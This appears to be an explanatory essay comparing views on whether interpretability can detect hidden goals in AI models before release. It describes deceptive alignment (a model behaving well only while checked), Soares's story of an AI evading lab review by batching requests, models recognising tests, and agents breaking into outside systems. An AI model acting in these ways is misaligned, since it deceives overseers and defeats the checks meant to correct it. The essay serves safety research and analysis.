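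Those conditions seem to have mattered a great deal. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the software and instructions from its coding product, the agents' tendency to break into outside systems could fall to less than a hundredth of its former level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it has an obvious interest in the result. If the result holds up, the agents did not have a goal of breaking into things that persisted across settings. They could still have had a general aim that did persist, such as doing what the instructions seem to reward, or they could have had a collection of habits, some of which the product's instructions switch off. Either would explain the fall.

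Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances. Finding out would require running the same model on many unrelated tasks, some possible and some impossible, with and without other agents to talk to, and recording what it does each time it gets stuck.

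## What each model implies for the value of taking AI systems apart

Running one model on many unrelated tasks would show what it usually does when it gets stuck, but developers can't test every situation it will meet after release. Some researchers therefore work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by identifying its parts and working out how they combine, as an engineer would explain a clock.

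People who expect advanced AI to be a coherent optimizer disagree about how much they need to look inside it. So do people who expect a messy complex system, even though taking a system apart might seem to work only on a coherent optimizer. Their views are easier to compare if we ask each of them if developers could tell, before releasing a model, whether it will act on a hidden goal. A hidden goal is an aim that the developers did not intend and that the model's behavior in tests does not reveal.

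### A coherent optimizer that behaves well in training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe in *Deceptive Alignment* how good behavior could conceal such a goal. They imagine that training has produced a network that is itself an optimizer. With enough varied training, the network may learn exactly what its developers reward. It may also learn that they will modify it if it scores badly, which gives it a reason to score well whatever its own goal is.

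Suppose developers train two AI managers, one that wants honest profit and one that wants the largest possible bank balance. The second knows that its developers will retrain it if they catch it hiding a debt. Both keep honest books in every exercise where someone checks, so training doesn't change either of them. Their behavior differs only once the second manager believes that nobody can catch or retrain it. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk, presents deception like the second manager's as the default outcome of training and the source of most of the existential risk from AI.

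Developers could try to train a model not to deceive them, but Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this will stop working as AI becomes more capable. To explain why, he invented a story about an AI that sends experiments to a biology laboratory and has been trained to drop any thought about deceiving its operators. It notices that long instructions cause long delays, but it can't consider the reason, which is that people are checking them. So it restates the problem as a network of points and connections, a general trick that has helped with other hard problems. It then finds that it can avoid the delay by sending a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has learned to evade review without having a thought that its training would have made it drop.

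Soares calls the story fanciful. He argues that evading review would help the AI with its task, and that a good problem solver will keep finding ways to use that fact. He also argues that training can't remove the AI's general tricks without making it useless. He therefore thinks developers would need to understand in depth how the AI combines its thoughts, and that a detector for deceptive thoughts would not be enough.

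One objection is that the AI in the story cares about its experiments but has only a trained reflex against deception. If it also wanted to be open with its operators, it would use the same problem-solving skills to avoid misleading them. This seems right, but we would still need to know what the AI wants, because an AI with the reflex and an AI with a real commitment to openness might behave identically in training.

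### Expecting a disaster without looking inside

Yudkowsky and Soares are enthusiastic about interpretability, even though they hold a view that seems to make internal understanding unnecessary. They think an observer doesn't need to know how a superhuman AI's network works to predict that it would defeat humanity, just as a spectator can predict that Kasparov will win at chess. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability.

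The two views are compatible because forecasting a disaster requires less knowledge than preventing one. A doctor may know that an untreated infection usually kills, but to cure it she has to know which drug works against the bacteria. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even reading all of an AI's thoughts would not let anyone arrange them as they liked.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, to show what kind of understanding would be useful. Its engineers could explain every number in the program, but they could not have listed its moves in advance without running it or doing the same calculations. They did know that it was trying to win, because they had written the part that scored positions. Nobody wrote the corresponding part of a language model. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to being able to handle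 the big problems in AI.

They also warn that researchers can understand a system at the wrong level. An explanation of how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds needs to describe the gears, and an account of the atoms would be accurate but useless. Similarly, someone could know every number in a network and still not know what the AI is trying to do.

The forecast amounts to assuming that every sufficiently capable model has a hidden goal. This can't help a developer choose between two models, and it depends on the claim that almost any goal would lead to disaster, which the theorems about power don't establish. The assumption also affects how much a test is worth. Suppose a test detects 80% of the models that have a hidden goal and never raises a false alarm. Someone who was 90% sure that a model had one should still be 64% sure after the model passes, while someone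 who started at 1% should end at 0.2%. They would disagree about releasing the model even if they agreed on the test's accuracy.

### Why parts may explain little in a complex system

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that trying to understand neural networks by reducing them to their parts is the wrong approach, because they are complex systems. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over the next, because many small influences combined and no single one was the reason. Hendrycks and Hiscott think much of what a network does is like this, and that nobody has shown that its reasoning follows steps a person could grasp.

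They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out. The numbers that make up an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billion times smaller. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far simpler. The explanation will mostly leave out the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

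Much of this is persuasive as an argument against explaining everything a model does, but it works less well against answering one question. "It plays to win" omits nearly everything about a chess program, but it is what an opponent most needs to know. One sentence might also satisfy a developer looking for a hidden goal, provided it was true in unusual cases too. However, an accurate explanation of one part of a model can still give the wrong forecast. In thousands of puzzles, Leela's look-ahead found the winning move, but its last layers chose another one.

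Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument with the field's record:

| Method | What researchers wanted to learn | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | What each neuron in an image network detects | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and typical pictures are hard to interpret |
| Saliency maps | Which parts of an image led to a decision | One method's maps barely changed when researchers gave layers of the network random values |
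| Finding the sentences that most activate a neuron in BERT, a language model | The neuron's role | A different set of sentences suggested a different role |
| Tracing a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters | Which components perform one task | It took months, and the explanation got worse when the format of the task changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which combinations of neurons stand for single concepts | They were worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests |

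Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from taking AI systems apart have been "roughly nonexistent". That was already harsh in 2025, and later work on small networks makes it harder to defend. Taufeeque and colleagues explained the Sokoban network's planning rules well enough to strengthen them and make the network solve a much larger maze. Researchers have also learned from past failures, and now routinely compare a probe with one trained on a random network, the kind of check that exposed the flaws in saliency maps. But the criticism is strongest for large models, and a network that only pushes boxes through mazes is very far from a large language model.

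The weather example also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott less than it seems to. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they still analyze the atmosphere by parts of a sensible size, dividing it into boxes and calculating how air, heat and moisture move between neighboring boxes. Their forecasts work for several days and then fail because small errors grow, as they do even in the one-line population equation. Someone could therefore understand an AI's mechanism completely and still be unable to predict its actions far ahead without running it.

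Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that removing a whole layer often changes a model's behavior little, which suggests that its organization matters more than any one component. They report using representation engineering to make models more honest, harder to trick and less able to recall dangerous knowledge. Like mechanistic interpretability, it requires access to the network's activations. The two approaches differ on the size of the parts to study and on whether researchers need to know how a pattern arises before they use it.

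### Why dissection may be the only way in

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei starts from almost the same description of AI and reaches the opposite conclusion. He quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who says that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results. Since no blueprint exists, the only way to learn the structure is to examine it, as biologists had to do with cells.

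Amodei argues that behavioral tests are especially weak at detecting deception, because the behavior they observe may itself be deceptive. He compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may yield some information but is clearly unreliable.

Olah's research program began with networks that classify images. Researchers found neurons that detect wheels and connect to others that detect cars. In language models, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, because these networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if "dog" is the pair of activations (1, 0), "bank" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "Tuesday" is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has the same value for "bank" and "Tuesday", so it can't distinguish them by itself, but the pair distinguishes all three. This works as long as few concepts are active at once.

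A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second, simpler network that learns a large set of patterns d_i and rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few of them. Its training minimizes

‖x − Σ f_i d_i‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

where f_i is the strength of pattern i. The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second is a penalty for using many patterns, with λ setting its size. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and used another AI system to label them. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, they had found about 3% of them at most.

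Amodei acknowledges that a list of concepts doesn't by itself make AI safer. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes the same complaint, describing a listener who heard a talk on AI risks and then one on interpretability, and asked what the point of the research was. In response, Amodei cites an exercise in which one Anthropic team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

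Amodei hopes that interpretability research will develop into something like an MRI scan for AI, which would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. In 2025 he bet that this would happen within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He also feared that AI would advance faster than the research. Hendrycks and Hiscott use the same comparison to argue against him, since an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. Their point about MRI is fair, but a scan can be useful without that detail, as when a doctor uses one to find a tumor.

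Yudkowsky and Soares use biology to show how hard it is to understand an AI by taking it apart. Biochemists understand organs much better than anyone understands the inside of an AI, even though AI researchers can record every activation and biochemists can't read the position of every atom. Biology has also had far more money and time. But its history suggests that partial knowledge can be useful, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

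### Partial understanding for particular tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now chooses a practical problem and measures whether its methods help solve it. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and it kept lowering the error in reconstructing activations without knowing how low the error had to be for the results to be useful.

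Researchers who tried the autoencoders on actual tasks had expected a detector built from a few understandable features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders remained good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's record of which people and places it has facts about. But when researchers already knew what they wanted to find, simpler methods usually worked better. Networks also compensate for damage, so removing a component may not show what it did. Tracing an agent through hundreds of steps is much harder than tracing one answer.

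The team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%. This was partly because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and then chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers therefore steered it away from the idea that it was in a test. Such a steering pattern can come from a single pair of prompts:

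v = h(prompt that suggests a test) − h(prompt that doesn't)

While the model runs, the researchers replace each list of activations h in some layer with h − αv, where v is the pattern being subtracted and α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting a pattern of this kind raised the rate to about 8%. A pattern from one pair of prompts worked better than any from the sparse autoencoders, a result that *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also emphasized.

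This is the most relevant result so far for hidden goals, because a company was about to release the model and its behavioral tests had stopped working. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the steering reduced the model's awareness of tests without removing it. But steering can also disturb a model in other ways, which might account for some of the 8%. The result fits both a hidden goal and a collection of habits, as did the result when Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" from a model's workspace.

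In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects to the new approach. He or she argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measurement, because a tool that puts a model's internal states into words can invent thoughts the model never had. Nanda's team had recognized a version of this danger. A lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such cases but miss a model that lies more carefully.

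The objection matters more if AI is a coherent optimizer, because the next model might conceal its aims in a way that today's measurements wouldn't detect. If AI is a collection of habits, a tool that finds many of them is useful even without a theory of the whole. But Nanda's team still treats understanding as a goal. It recommends testing an explanation by making predictions from it, for example that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. A researcher whose predictions of this kind are reliably correct understands part of the system, though perhaps a small part.

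### Looking for a hidden goal before release

Developers could look for a hidden goal by watching what the model does or reading its internals. They could also limit and monitor the model so that missing a hidden goal would do less harm.

Behavioral tests can show that a model misbehaves, but they are poor evidence that it won't. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its developers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. Over a million uses, that could still be nearly 3,000 incidents. This calculation applies only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Researchers can try to ensure this by making the tests more realistic, editing the model's written reasoning to conclude that the situation is real, or questioning many copies that can't coordinate their answers.

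Studying behavior has already revealed a lot. In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of AI deception in real situations, because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. The Hugging Face agents' undisguised plans have since provided such evidence without any tools for studying activations. Behavioral evidence would be much weaker for a model that knew that people read what it writes.

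Reading a model's internals should help most if the model is a coherent optimizer. If one goal drives its behavior in many settings, some representation of that goal probably influences the network in all of them, and researchers could remove it and see what changes. In a messy system, researchers would have no single thing to look for, because each harmful tendency might have its own representation, which might be active only in situations they never tried. However, a coherent optimizer would have a reason to make its internal states hard to read if it knew that developers trained against what they found there.

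In either case, failing to find a goal is weak evidence that there isn't one. If researchers have identified 3% of a model's concepts, the goal could be among the other 97%. The exercise with planted flaws doesn't show how likely researchers are to miss a hidden goal, because people had chosen the flaw and the teams knew there was one to find. A hidden goal that developed during ordinary training might be harder to describe and might not fit into the single words that Gurnee and colleagues' method detects.

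Hendrycks's textbook describes safety as a "wicked problem" that needs continuing effort, unlike a mathematical puzzle, which can be solved once. People who take this view tend to put more weight on safeguards outside the model. A company can restrict an agent's internet access, have another AI read its actions, require a person to approve payments, and stop everything when something looks wrong. These safeguards don't reveal whether the model has a hidden goal, but they limit the damage if it does, and they also work against harmful habits that serve no goal. They depend on the barriers holding, and the barriers between OpenAI's agents failed in July.

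In his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Nanda recommends a portfolio of such methods. He has become enthusiastic about probes, which he calls boring but effective. A probe takes little compute, so a company could run one on everything a model does and use slower checks only on what the probe flags.

How much a portfolio of methods helps depends on whether they fail together. Suppose a behavioral test, a probe and a monitoring system each miss 20% of the models with a hidden goal. Together they will miss only 0.8% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same models, for instance because those models recognize every kind of check. Failures are more likely to be independent in a messy system, since an optimizer trying to avoid detection would look for ways around all three. The Sonnet 4.5 result suggests that even an imperfect method for examining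 a model's internals can fail for different reasons than a behavioral test, since steering exposed misbehavior that the tests alone had missed.
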